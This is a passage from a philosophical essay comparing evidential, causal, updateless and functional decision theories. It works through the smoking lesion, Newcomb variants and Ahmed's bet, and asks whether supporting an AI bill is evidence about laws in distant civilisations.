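Someone who agrees with Carlsmith about the twins can no longer hold that an act's evidence never matters when the act has no influence, but she can still reject the argument for the bill. Two of the four combinations of choices are impossible for the twins, while all four entries in the supporter's table are possible. With an evidential shift of one in a million, good laws elsewhere are almost exactly as likely whether or not the supporter writes. Carlsmith thinks his point still holds when the copies differ slightly, such as when one wears a blue hat and the other a red one, but a woman on another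 planet differs from the supporter much more than that.

Another question is what kind of correlation should count. The twins match because they carry out the same reasoning. Functional decision theory, a form of the logical decision theory that some voters follow, is meant to count links of this kind and ignore other correlations, although nobody has stated precisely how it applies to agents who are merely similar. The supporter's evidence could come from reasoning she shares with people elsewhere, or from conditions that make both her letter and good laws elsewhere more likely. Someone persuaded by the twins example could count the first kind of evidence and disregard the second, and the best-known objection to EDT gives her a reason to do so.

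### Managing the news

Lewis (1981), in *Causal Decision Theory*, called Jeffrey's theory simple, elegant and powerful, but "not quite right". He wrote that in Newcomb problems it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Gibbard and Harper held that a rational person asks, for each act, what would happen if she did it. Someone who manages the news instead asks what she would learn by doing it. As Gallow puts the complaint, EDT can favour an act that brings good news even when the act makes the world worse than the alternatives would.

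The standard example is the smoking lesion, an imagined case in which cigarettes are harmless and a gene causes both smoking and cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher raised a similar possibility in the 1950s. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) sets out the structure of the example, and some invented figures show how the theories apply to it.

Suppose half of a group of 1,000 people have the gene, which works by making people crave cigarettes. The craving affects 90% of those with the gene and 10% of those without it. Of the people with the craving, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of the people without it. Whether or not they smoke, 60% of those with the gene get cancer, compared with 10% of those without it.

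There are then 500 smokers, of whom 370 have the gene, and 500 non-smokers, of whom 130 have it. So 47% of smokers get cancer, compared with 23% of non-smokers. Suppose that someone values the pleasure of smoking at 1 and cancer at −100, and knows nothing about herself beyond these figures:

| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| She smokes | 1 − 47 = −46 | 1 − 35 = −34 |
| She does not smoke | −23 | −35 |

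CDT uses the same 35% chance of cancer in both rows, because smoking doesn't affect it, and recommends smoking. EDT apparently recommends giving up a harmless pleasure to receive good news about one's genes. Almost everyone finds this absurd. *An odd decision theory* (Pruss, 2025) makes it look even more absurd by replacing cigarettes with ice cream. If a gene that causes a horrible death also makes people likely to choose one flavour, EDT recommends always choosing the other, however much better the first one tastes.

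The supporter's letter can have this structure. When she was 60% likely to support the bill in favourable conditions and 40% likely in unfavourable ones, her support raised the probability of good laws elsewhere from 44% to 56%. The conditions correspond to the gene. A causalist will say that writing for the sake of that evidence is like refusing a cigarette in the hope of not having the gene.

### The tickle defence

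Some evidentialists reply that EDT, properly applied, recommends smoking. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this "tickle defence" most fully, and Vassend also counts Jeffrey and Paul Horwich among those who think that evidential probabilities can capture whatever CDT gets right. In the example, the gene leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, or tickle. A person who is wondering whether to smoke can tell whether she has one. Once she takes that into account, her choice has nothing to add:

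| What she knows about herself | Chance of cancer if she smokes | Chance of cancer if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 23% |
| She has the craving | 55% | 55% |
| She does not have the craving | 15% | 15% |

Her craving is the evidence that she is at risk of cancer, and she already has that evidence. The craving screens off smoking from cancer, so with either kind of self-knowledge, smoking is worth one unit more than not smoking, and EDT agrees with CDT.

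The defence works only if the gene affects the choice through the craving alone. Suppose it also affected how people weigh a craving against other considerations. Two people with equally strong cravings might then decide differently because only one had the gene, and neither would have felt anything that revealed this. Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, tried to make the defence less dependent on how the causes work. They argued that it rests on assumptions about rational deliberation that are weak enough to justify EDT.

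Critics argue that introspection does not reliably break the correlation, using mathematical models of deliberation in which a person revises her beliefs as she leans towards one option. Huttegger replies in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that introspection does break the correlation in some forms of deliberation, though he describes his proposal as modest. Stern reports wide agreement that self-knowledge sometimes fails to break the correlation. His example is a Newcomb player who learns that the predictor has forecast both her first inclination and whether she will follow it.

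### What the defence does to the argument for a bill

An evidentialist who uses the tickle defence to escape from the smoking lesion may lose the evidence on which the argument for legislation depends. Suppose that conditions influence the supporter only through how concerned she is about AI. In favourable conditions she has a 70% chance of being concerned, and in unfavourable ones 30%. If she is concerned, she is 75% likely to support the bill, and if she isn't, 25% likely. These figures give the same overall chances of support as before, 60% and 40%. But she knows whether she is concerned:

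| What she knows about herself | Good laws elsewhere if she supports the bill | Good laws elsewhere if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 44% |
| She is concerned about AI | 62% | 62% |
| She is not concerned about AI | 38% | 38% |

Her concern is favorable evidence about other worlds, and she has that evidence even if she stays home. The 12-point shift came from assuming that she didn't already know she was concerned.

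So the defender of the argument faces a dilemma. If she says that EDT permits smoking for a person who has the craving, the same reasoning permits a person concerned about AI to do nothing about it. If she rejects the tickle defence, her letter still counts as evidence, but she has to explain why she wouldn't also refuse the cigarette.

She can argue that her case is different. Like the reluctant voters, she may know her inclination without knowing whether her reasons will lead her to act. Finding out may be evidence about people elsewhere who share her concern and reasons. Stern's predictor relies on this gap between having an inclination and acting on it. But to be consistent, she must also refuse the cigarette if the gene affects what people conclude when they deliberate about smoking.

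Introspection surely reduces the evidential shift, and the invented example allows a rough estimate of how large the reduction must be to change EDT's recommendation. Her shift was one in a million, and the smallest shift that would justify writing was nine in a hundred million. If knowing her own motives screens off more than 91% of the shift, EDT recommends that she not write.

Jeffrey proposed a stricter condition that takes away the rest. He called a decision *ratifiable* if, supposing the agent has finally made it, carrying it out still looks at least as good as the alternatives. Suppose the supporter has decided to write but has not yet begun. Her decision has already provided whatever evidence it gives about other worlds. She would gain 10 and lose 100 by actually writing the letter, so she would do better to change her mind. The decision to write is therefore not ratifiable, while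 the decision not to write is. An evidentialist who adopts this rule takes both of Newcomb's boxes and does not write letters for the sake of other worlds.

### Free choices as interventions

The tickle defence depends on what a person knows about her motives. A different view, which Stern traces to the philosophers Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, would remove the evidence even if she knew nothing about them. On this view, a real choice is an intervention that sets the act from outside, and so removes the arrow from conditions to support in the causal diagrams. Evidentialists and causalists can then use the same formula, with probabilities conditional on the act, and their disagreement is about what makes an act a choice.

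In Newcomb's problem, the view oddly implies that a player should be confident, given the predictor's record, that she is not intervening. The interventionist replies that she should then be confident that she is not really choosing. Standards of rationality apply only to real choices, so she should do what would be best if she were really choosing. The supporter would likewise have to treat writing as up to her while she deliberates, even if she suspects that her way of thinking, which she shares with people on other planets, will settle whether she writes.

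Stern points out two gaps in this argument. One concerns people with information about the future. Suppose an oracle has told a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better when the cause is the mother's smoking than when it is a genetic condition. If she starts smoking, even by an entirely free choice, that is evidence that smoking will be the cause and that the baby doesn't have the condition, even though smoking can't change the baby's genes.

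For the supporter, the equivalent would be an oracle who told her that the bill would pass. In the earlier example, when her support had nothing to do with conditions, favourable conditions were 70% likely if the bill passed with her support and 75% likely if it passed without it. Good laws elsewhere would then be 62% likely if she supported the bill and 65% likely if she didn't. A free choice would therefore be evidence about other worlds, but that evidence would count against supporting the bill. Since she has no oracle, this gap doesn't affect her argument.

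The other gap matters more, because it involves only ordinary ignorance. The same problem arose with the two meteorologists, whose forecasts made rain in New Orleans evidence about the air in Shanghai. Suppose the supporter thinks it equally likely that people like her write letters 80% of the time or 40% of the time. If she writes, the probability of the 80% rate rises to 2/3, and if she doesn't, it falls to 1/4. Her choice is therefore evidence about people she can't affect, even though no arrow leads into it from anything else in the diagram.

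Stern's way of closing this gap is to restrict the chances of real choices. Under *Chance Transparency*, a person who is really choosing is certain of the chance that she will choose each option. Under the stronger *Chance Indifference*, those chances are equal, so with two options each has a chance of 1/2. Either rule is enough here. If her own act has the same chance whichever hypothesis about other people is true, it can't favour one hypothesis over the other:

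| The supporter's chance of writing | Others' expected rate if she writes | Others' expected rate if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or 40%, the same as theirs | 67% | 50% |
| Known to be 60%, whatever theirs is | 60% | 60% |

Stern proves that if two events are independent under every candidate set of chances, and one of the events has the same chance under every set, then the two events are also independent for someone who doesn't know which set is right.

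The supporter probably satisfies neither rule. To be certain of her own chance of writing, she must already know how often people like her write or think that her chance has no connection with theirs. Chance Indifference is stranger, because if everyone who really chooses whether to write has a chance of 1/2, then about half of them write across a large universe, and no argument for or against AI laws can change that proportion much. Stern leaves open whether such rules are true, but remarks that if Chance Indifference is naive, its failure could begin a new argument against CDT, which would suit the supporter.

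### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidentialists, in turn, object to taking both boxes by asking why, if causalists are so rational, they have so little money. Lewis named this argument "Why ain'cha rich?" Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents it as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, people who choose like Erica average $900,000 a game and people who choose like Chloe average $101,000. Nobody disputes these figures, and both players could have worked them out before they chose.

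Lewis answered that the one-boxers are "richly pre-rewarded". The predictor has put more money in front of them, and their decision to leave a thousand dollars behind does nothing to make them richer. Schwarz compares this to a dinner at which guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but this has no bearing on who is right about rational choice, because such comparisons are relevant only when everyone faces the same choice.

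An evidentialist might object that the two players in Newcomb's problem do face the same choice. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, tests this with a variant in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box only for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed players usually take one box and green-eyed players usually take both, the blue-eyed players will be far richer. But they are richer because of their eyes, and those who took one box needlessly gave up a thousand dollars. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor works by scanning players' brains for a feature that one-boxers tend to have, this feature gives them the same unearned advantage as blue eyes.

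As Wells acknowledges in a note, the comparison leaves out a difference in what the two players know. The blue-eyed player knows the colour of her eyes, so EDT recommends that she take both boxes. Newcomb's player doesn't know what is in her brain, and her choice is her best evidence of it. An evidentialist can therefore accept everything Wells says about blue eyes and still take one box.

Gallow's Chloe tries to make the comparison fair by giving both players the same opportunities. A two-boxer should expect the box to be full in a tenth of her games. Over those games she would average $101,000, while taking one box would average $100,000. Erica, who takes one box, should expect it to be full in nine-tenths of hers. She would average $900,000, while taking both would average $901,000. Chloe soon finds a problem with this test in another game, where a predictor who is right 80% of the time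 hides $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player to leave shut. Whichever door she chooses, she averages $20 and the other would have averaged $80, so neither choice passes the test. She eventually concludes that the sign of a rational person is how much wealth she creates over the long run, rather than how much she ends up with.

Wells also turns the argument against EDT. He constructs a game in which a fair coin gives everyone equal opportunities, but someone who follows EDT pays $2,000 to avoid a piece of information. She loses $1,000 a game on average, while a causalist gains $1,000.

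Nobody can make any of these comparisons for AI laws, because nobody can observe other civilisations. Even if records of their laws existed, causalists could explain the difference by background conditions. In the example of favourable and unfavourable conditions, good laws elsewhere are 56% likely for those who support the bill and 44% likely for those who do not, because more of the supporters live in favourable conditions. If non-supporters lived in favourable conditions as often as supporters do, the figure would be 56% for them too, and they would also save the time that supporting the bill takes.

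Lewis thought the argument about riches ended in a standoff, since each side can consistently keep its original beliefs. Bales agrees in *Richness and rationality* that the argument does not resolve the dispute. Papers on Newcomb's problem were still appearing in 2026, including *When to take one box, when to take two* and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*.

Price (2011) proposes a compromise in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. He would define causation partly by its role in guiding the probabilities that a deliberating person uses, so that causal and evidential reasoning could not diverge in the usual way. His compromise favours taking one box in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem, but agrees with the causalists in realistic ones. The supporter's link to distant civilisations is an ordinary likeness between minds,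 so she can't assume that the compromise would favour her.

### Ahmed's bet on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has tried to break the standoff with a case in which following CDT means certain loss. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on a proposition P, which he has written on a slip of paper:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
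| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the world's past made Suzie take Bet 2. She believes that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does, and that she is still free to choose. Ahmed makes P precise by having her raise her hand to take Bet 1 and lower it to take Bet 2. P is then the claim that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determined that she would now lower her hand.

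Bet 1 leaves Suzie $9 better off than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, and she can't influence what happened in 10 million BC, so CDT recommends Bet 1. If x is her probability for P, the causal value of Bet 1 is 11x − 1 and that of Bet 2 is 11x − 10, a difference of 9 for every x. But she knows before she chooses that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

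Some replies that evidentialists face in other cases don't work against this bet. A tickle can't screen off Suzie's choice from P, because her taking Bet 2 guarantees that P is true whatever she knows about her motives. The case also needs no predictor with an unexplained ability, because it relies on determinism, which many people take seriously as a description of the actual world.

Some causalists see no problem. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz says that so far as he has an intuition, Bet 1 looks like the better choice. He could defend it with Lewis's reply to the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. People who take Bet 1 always lose a dollar, but given their past, they would have lost ten by taking Bet 2. Ahmed objects that no one with that past could have taken Bet 2 without breaking a law of nature.

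Schwarz is more troubled by a second case of Ahmed's, about the laws themselves. Elga (2021) gives a version of it in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. Suppose you care only about speaking the truth and are confident of some deterministic theory, and someone asks you whether it is true. Surely you should answer yes. But causalists usually work out what would happen if you acted otherwise by holding the past fixed, and then a law would have to have failed. If the theory is true and determines that you will answer no, your answer will be false. Had you answered yes instead, one of the theory's laws would have failed, so "yes" would have been false too. If the theory is true and determines that you will answer yes, then by the same reasoning either answer would be true. This method therefore gives you no reason to prefer the answer you believe.

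Causalists have suggested several ways to avoid the problem. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco treats the laws as a kind of predictor and examines how the value of each option changes as a person becomes surer of what she will do. Cian Dorr holds that if you had acted otherwise, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. Schwarz thinks this view gives the right result about the laws but has drawbacks. He also discusses proposals to bring in impossible worlds, or to deny that the question about the laws is a genuine decision problem. Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren propose that causalists stop considering what would happen if a person did something that she is determined not to do.

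Ahmed's bet gives the supporter only limited help. If his argument succeeds, it shows that CDT as Lewis and others stated it is false, but not that EDT is true. Some philosophers have designed revised causal theories that recommend taking Bet 2 and still recommend taking both of Newcomb's boxes. A defender of such a theory could agree with Ahmed about the bet and still advise the supporter against writing. Her letter also differs from Suzie's choice, which settles whether P is true, because it doesn't settle anything about the laws on other planets.

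### Which objections are fatal

If only an act's effects can count in its favour, premise 5 is false and the argument for the bill fails, however similar people in different worlds are. The objection that she has no influence and the objection that she is managing the news would each lead to this result if correct. Carlsmith's twins are the best reason to doubt the objection about influence. If the tickle defence works, the objection about managing the news is much weaker, but the argument for the bill may be too. Someone who is still unsure after considering these objections can hedge between the theories.

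Hedging does not answer the claim that the supporter's choice gives her no evidence. A complete tickle defence, Jeffrey's test of ratifiability and Stern's rules about chance would each remove premise 3 without refuting EDT. In the invented example, supporting the bill would then be worth −90 under both theories.

An incomplete tickle defence only weakens the argument, by an amount that depends on how well she knows herself:

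| Share of the evidence that self-knowledge removes | Value of support under EDT |
|---|---|
| None | 910 |
| 50% | 410 |
| 80% | 110 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | −40 |

The causalists' answers to "Why ain'cha rich?" remove one reason for believing EDT but leave the others intact, so they don't refute it either. Similarly, Ahmed's bet removes a reason for believing CDT but doesn't show that any letter is evidence about another world.

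## What is left of the argument once the news is known

EDT uses probabilities conditional on the act and on everything the person already knows. Writing a letter can therefore be good news only about things she has not yet learned. As a bill moves towards a vote, she usually learns more, so writing the letter gives her less new evidence.

### Before the vote, after a poll and after passage

The supporter from the earlier example is 60% likely to back the bill in favourable conditions and 40% likely in unfavourable ones. Before the vote, with no other information, the evidential shift is 12 percentage points.

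Suppose instead that she first sees a large poll of people like her. They also support the bill more often when conditions are favourable, so the poll is good evidence about the conditions. Say the poll is right 95% of the time and indicates that conditions are favourable.

Or suppose she has seen no poll, but the bill has already passed and she is deciding whether to write in support of it anyway. The bill had a 65% chance of passing in favourable conditions and a 25% chance in unfavourable ones.

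| What she knows when she decides | Good laws elsewhere if she supports the bill | Good laws elsewhere if she does not | Evidential shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| The bill has passed | 68% | 58% | about 10 points |
| The poll points to favourable conditions | 78% | 76% | about 2 points |
| Conditions are favourable | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Learning that the bill passed leaves most of the shift in place, because passage is only a rough sign of the conditions and her own choice still adds information about them. The poll is a much better sign, so her choice adds little once she has seen it. If she has seen the poll and also knows that the bill passed, the remaining shift is about one point. Her choice would add nothing if she knew the conditions themselves, which are the common cause.

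An odd consequence of the second row is that EDT could recommend writing in support of a bill that is already law, even if the letter could have no effect on anything. In the invented example, a letter was worth 1,000 units as evidence and had a downside of 100. If passage reduced the evidential value in the same proportion as in the second row, the letter would still be worth about 800 units, so EDT would still recommend writing it.

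### When both boxes are transparent

The purest case of news arriving before a choice is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player can see into both boxes. As MacDermott and colleagues set it up, the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it forecasts that she would leave the thousand behind *on seeing the million there*. (If the forecast were simply about what she would do, a contrary player could make it wrong every time by taking one box only when the million was missing.)

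Under EDT, as under CDT, she should now take both boxes. In the causal diagram, the path from her choice to the million runs through the prediction, and seeing the prediction blocks that path. But a 99% reliable predictor will usually have foreseen this, so people who follow either theory usually find the second box empty. They average $11,000, compared with $990,010 for people who would take one box on seeing the million. Under both theories, a player who could bind herself in advance to taking one box should therefore do so.

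Voters have already learned from polls part of what their own votes would be evidence about, so a vote is likely to have less value under EDT than under theories on which a person chooses for everyone who reasons as she does.

### The postal worker's secret

Oesterheld sums up the difficulty as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". He imagines that one of the twenty players in his donation game has decided to give the others $2 apiece instead of keeping $5, and takes her postcard to the post office. A postal worker who has learned to predict the players almost perfectly tells her that 18 of the other 19 will keep the money. Her own choice is no longer much evidence about theirs. She will get $2 if she gives and $7 if she doesn't, so she decides to keep the $5.

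She later realises that the postal worker told everyone much the same thing, and that this was why almost all of them kept the money. Each player gained by using the information, but the group would have done better without it. News that everyone else was giving would have had the same effect, because a player who hears it also does better by keeping her $5.

A supporter's letter may be evidence about the reasoning she shares with strangers on other planets, but she can also learn about that reasoning by watching other people on Earth. This can weaken the argument for supporting a bill, even though nobody can poll a distant civilisation.

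Suppose that people like her back AI laws at the same unknown rate everywhere, and that she starts with a uniform prior over that rate. If she has seen n of them choose, her own choice changes the rate she expects by 1 / (n + 3). With no observations, that is 33 percentage points. After 1,000 observations it is 0.1 points, and after a million it is about one in a million, the same shift as in the invented example. After about 11 million, it would be too small to justify her letter, even if the chance of good laws changed by as much as the rate did.

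If the rate differs from planet to planet, observations on Earth and her letter are both less informative about the others. The argument avoids the difficulty for distant civilisations only if her choice is evidence about them in a way that other people's choices are not. That could be true in a large enough universe, which might contain people far more like her than anyone on Earth is. Even after polling her neighbours, she would be unsure what those people would do, and her own decision might be the best evidence available.

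### Paying not to know

Someone who follows EDT may want to avoid information that can destroy the value of an act. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a game called Optional Newcomb, in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the player pays them $1. The predictor has forecast both whether she will pay and which boxes she will take. She knows that once she has seen what is in the opaque box, the best choice under EDT will be to take both boxes, whatever she saw. If she doesn't pay, she should therefore expect to see an empty box, so under EDT she should pay.

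Wells's *Evidence and Rationalization* shows that the same thing happens when looking is optional and free, using a predictor that is right only 60% of the time. Taking the opaque box unseen has a news value of $600,000. Looking first means taking both boxes, which has a news value of 0.4 × $1,001,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $401,000. Preferring not to look conflicts with the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that it is always rational to gather free evidence before deciding.

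A campaigner for an AI bill could be in the same position. Suppose she has received a free poll but hasn't read it yet. It would show how common support for such bills is among people like her, so thoroughly that her own letter could add no further evidence. It would also show whether the vote is close. She thinks there is a 1% chance that it is, in which case she has a one in 100,000 chance of being pivotal. Otherwise she has none. Her overall chance is therefore one in ten million, as in the invented example, and the other figures are also the same.

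If she reads the poll, she will write only if the vote is close. Her letter would then have an expected effect worth 1,000 units and cost 100, so reading is worth 1% of 900, or 9 units. The table compares her options with leaving the poll unread and doing nothing:

| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| She reads the poll, and writes only if the vote is close | 9 | 9 |
| She leaves it unread and writes | −90 | 910 |
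| She leaves it unread and does not write | 0 | 0 |

Under CDT she should read the poll, but under EDT she should delete it and be willing to give up as much as 901 units to avoid reading it.

An evidentialist can question the 9 in the right-hand column, which is based on the assumption that staying at home because of a poll is as bad a sign as staying at home out of indifference. If staying at home because of a poll is no sign either way, and she was equally likely to write or not beforehand, reading the poll is worth 509. That is still less than 910, so not reading it remains better, but by a smaller margin. The original assumption is reasonable if campaigners elsewhere have polls of their own. If she reads her poll, that is then evidence that they are reading theirs and staying at home, as the players did after visiting the post office.

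Isaacs and Levinstein think some other cases are worse for EDT than this kind. The player in Optional Newcomb gets something for her dollar, because paying it stops her later self from making a choice she now regards as a mistake. If the campaigner could commit herself to writing no matter what the poll showed, she would gladly read it. Wells adds that CDT also violates Good's theorem in some cases, so a violation alone can't decide between the theories. An evidentialist who adopts Jeffrey's test of ratifiability could also read the poll without losing anything, but only by giving up the argument for the bill.

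### John and the red light

Isaacs and Levinstein's main example has no later choice for the dollar to protect. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin. They will release John unharmed if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First he goes through two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes red or green. It is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later flash is red too. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. John knows he will make the same decision every time he sees a red light, and he has just seen one.

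Imagine 1,000 such kidnappings in which the coin landed tails and 1,000 in which it landed heads:

| | Red flashes seen by people facing torture | Red flashes seen by people facing release | Chance of torture, given a red flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone refuses to pay | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Everyone pays | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% |

Paying lowers the probability of torture from 90% to 86.7%, so under EDT John should pay. Yet the kidnappers torture 1,000 people either way. Paying only adds red flashes, some of them meaningless, so each flash is weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument now counts against evidentialists, since those who pay suffer just as often and have less money. The tickle defence doesn't help, because only what John does matters, whatever he feels beforehand.

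Evidentialists still have some replies. One is that John has learned only that he sees red at least once, which is no more likely to mean torture if he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that most philosophers reject this way of counting evidence, and that a small change to the example avoids it by making one round's light bright and the other's dim, in random order. No two flashes are then alike, and the figures in the table hold. They accept that a ratifiability test would probably stop John from paying, but distrust such tests because they sometimes rule out every option. The philosopher Arif Ahmed would apply the charge of behaving like an ostrich only to theories that recommend changing one's beliefs directly, for instance with a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT does not recommend the pill, but this is a weak defense if it recommends paying for the red lights.

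### Choosing what one ought to do

The campaigner who would rather stay at home can't use the poll as an excuse, because under EDT she ought not to read it. Wells compares this kind of move to drinking a bottle of mouthwash to get out of studying. The student no longer ought to study, since she ought to go to hospital, but drinking the mouthwash was irrational. Wells worries about theories that allow what he calls rationalisation, where someone takes a step the theory permits and so changes its advice in a direction she can foresee.

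In his example, Sue may take box A or box B, one of which holds $100. She may first look at a red switch or a green switch, but not both. A reliable predictor has forecast which box she will take, then used coin tosses to place the money and set the switches. For each forecast there are four equally likely arrangements:

| If the forecast was A | If the forecast was B |
|---|---|
| Money in A, both switches on | Money in B, both switches on |
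| Money in A, only green on | Money in B, only red on |
| Money in B, only green on | Money in A, only red on |
| Money in B, both switches off | Money in A, both switches off |

Suppose Sue looks at the red switch and finds it on. If she takes A, the forecast was almost certainly A, and the only arrangement that fits has the money in A, so taking A is worth $100. If she takes B, two of the three arrangements that fit have the money in B, so taking B is worth $67. If the red switch is off, the same reasoning makes A worth $33 and B worth nothing. Either way, EDT requires her to take A. If she looks at the green switch instead, EDT requires her to take B, whatever she sees. Before she looks, all her options are worth $50, so EDT permits her to look at either switch.

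Sue can therefore decide which box EDT will require by deciding where to look. Under CDT, if she starts out thinking she is equally likely to take either box, each box remains worth $50 whatever she sees. Wells imagines Sue sharing the winnings with a duplicate called Lu, with whom she can't communicate. Sue looks at the red switch and Lu at the green one, and they start fighting over which box to take. They both knew in advance that they would fight and which side each would be on.

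Wells admits he has not proved that rationalisation is always irrational, and an evidentialist may accept rationalisation in a case this contrived. Supporters of AI bills are unlikely to face such a case. The poll is a more practical worry, since campaigners have to decide which polls to read.

### A rule fixed in advance

One repair is to choose a rule before the evidence arrives, then keep to it. Theories that do this are called "updateless". Oesterheld illustrates the idea with a perfectly trustworthy predictor that tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it foresees that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the rule of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only costs you $100, but an updateless agent still pays because it keeps to the rule.

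A supporter who follows a rule set in advance still uses what she learns. In Oesterheld's example, an apple turns out to taste foul, and anyone would have resolved in advance to throw such an apple away. Her rule can likewise include dropping a bill if she discovers that it would do harm.

MacDermott and colleagues show that an updateless version of EDT takes one box even when both are transparent. This version would also let the campaigner read her poll. Judged in advance, a rule of writing regardless of the poll is worth 910, while a rule of writing only if the vote is close is worth 9, so she reads the poll and writes whatever the result. If her link to people elsewhere is shared reasoning, she has no reason to write after the bill has passed. People who follow the same rule on other planets will write while their letters can still make a difference, and nobody gains if they all write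 again afterwards.

A campaigner who follows the rule that was best in advance must sometimes do what she can see is worse. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion, grants that people who take one transparent box usually end up rich, but maintains that the rational choice is to take both and be sure of $1,000 more. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* gives a harsher example. The last person in the universe can see a live bomb in the left-hand box. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put it there because it forecast that she would take the right-hand box. The best rule in advance was to take the left-hand box, since the predictor almost never puts a bomb there for people who would take it, but following that rule now means taking the bomb. The campaigner who writes after reading that the vote is not close makes the same kind of sacrifice,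 though she risks only an afternoon.

### Choosing for everyone who runs the same procedure

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a different repair. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a person treats her way of deciding as something like a computer program that may be running in many places. She considers what would follow from each output the program could give, and picks the one with the best results across all the places where it runs, as MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) explains. Two people who know they both follow FDT will therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

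Isaacs and Levinstein observe that FDT uses the same formula as CDT but divides the world differently. CDT holds fixed whatever the act can't influence, while FDT holds fixed whatever the decision procedure can't influence. In Newcomb's problem the prediction depends on the player's procedure, so under FDT the player should take one box. John's procedure has no effect on how the coin landed, so under FDT he should keep his dollar. Someone who is sure that one-boxing is right can therefore reject EDT's conclusion about John without accepting CDT.

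Under FDT, the value of supporting a bill depends on where the evidence comes from. If all 1,000 units come from people elsewhere who run the same procedure as the supporter, her support is worth 910, as it was under EDT. If they come from conditions that encourage both her letter and good laws elsewhere, her support is worth −90, as it was under CDT. In FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, as in the updateless theories, a poll does not cancel the connection.

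It is less clear how FDT applies when similar people know different things. loops (2026), in *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, imagines 1,000 identical agents who can each pay $1. If anyone pays, everyone who did not pay gets $1 million. If nothing distinguishes the agents, they will all pay or all refuse, so they should refuse. But if each has a serial number, the best plan is for exactly one of them to pay. Agents who use FDT to choose whole plans can find this solution, although the original paper does not explain how they would settle on the same volunteer. loops believes that agents who use FDT to choose single acts would all refuse. Supporters of a bill that needs only a few more letters would face the same ambiguity.

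A deeper objection is that nobody knows how to work out what would follow if a procedure gave an output that it does not give. *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes someone who discovers that she is a robot running a program called A. She takes action X, later simulates A, and finds that it produces X. It is a mathematical fact that A produces X in that situation, so asking what would have happened if A had produced Y is like asking what would have happened if 7 were even.

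*Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends FDT, acknowledges that a full version would need a theory of such suppositions and of what makes two procedures similar. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, lists the lack of such a theory among FDT's main challenges. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2026) argues that the problem has no solution because the suppositions FDT needs do not exist. Taylor therefore considers the difficulty philosophical as well as technical, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares had described it as only technical. If Taylor is right, FDT is not well defined and can't be made precise. Its advice to a supporter would then be undefined too, except where common sense supplies an answer, as it does for exact copies but not for a woman on another planet who reasons roughly as the supporter does.

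Taylor limits the objection to the 2017 proposal. An updateless version of EDT needs no such suppositions, only the probability of each outcome given that a person follows a certain rule, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute. A supporter who adopts it can read every poll and still count her letter as evidence about other worlds. But she again faces the smoking lesion problem, where MacDermott and colleagues think the two theories may give different answers. That problem raises the question of whether conditions that merely encourage her to write should count in favour of writing.
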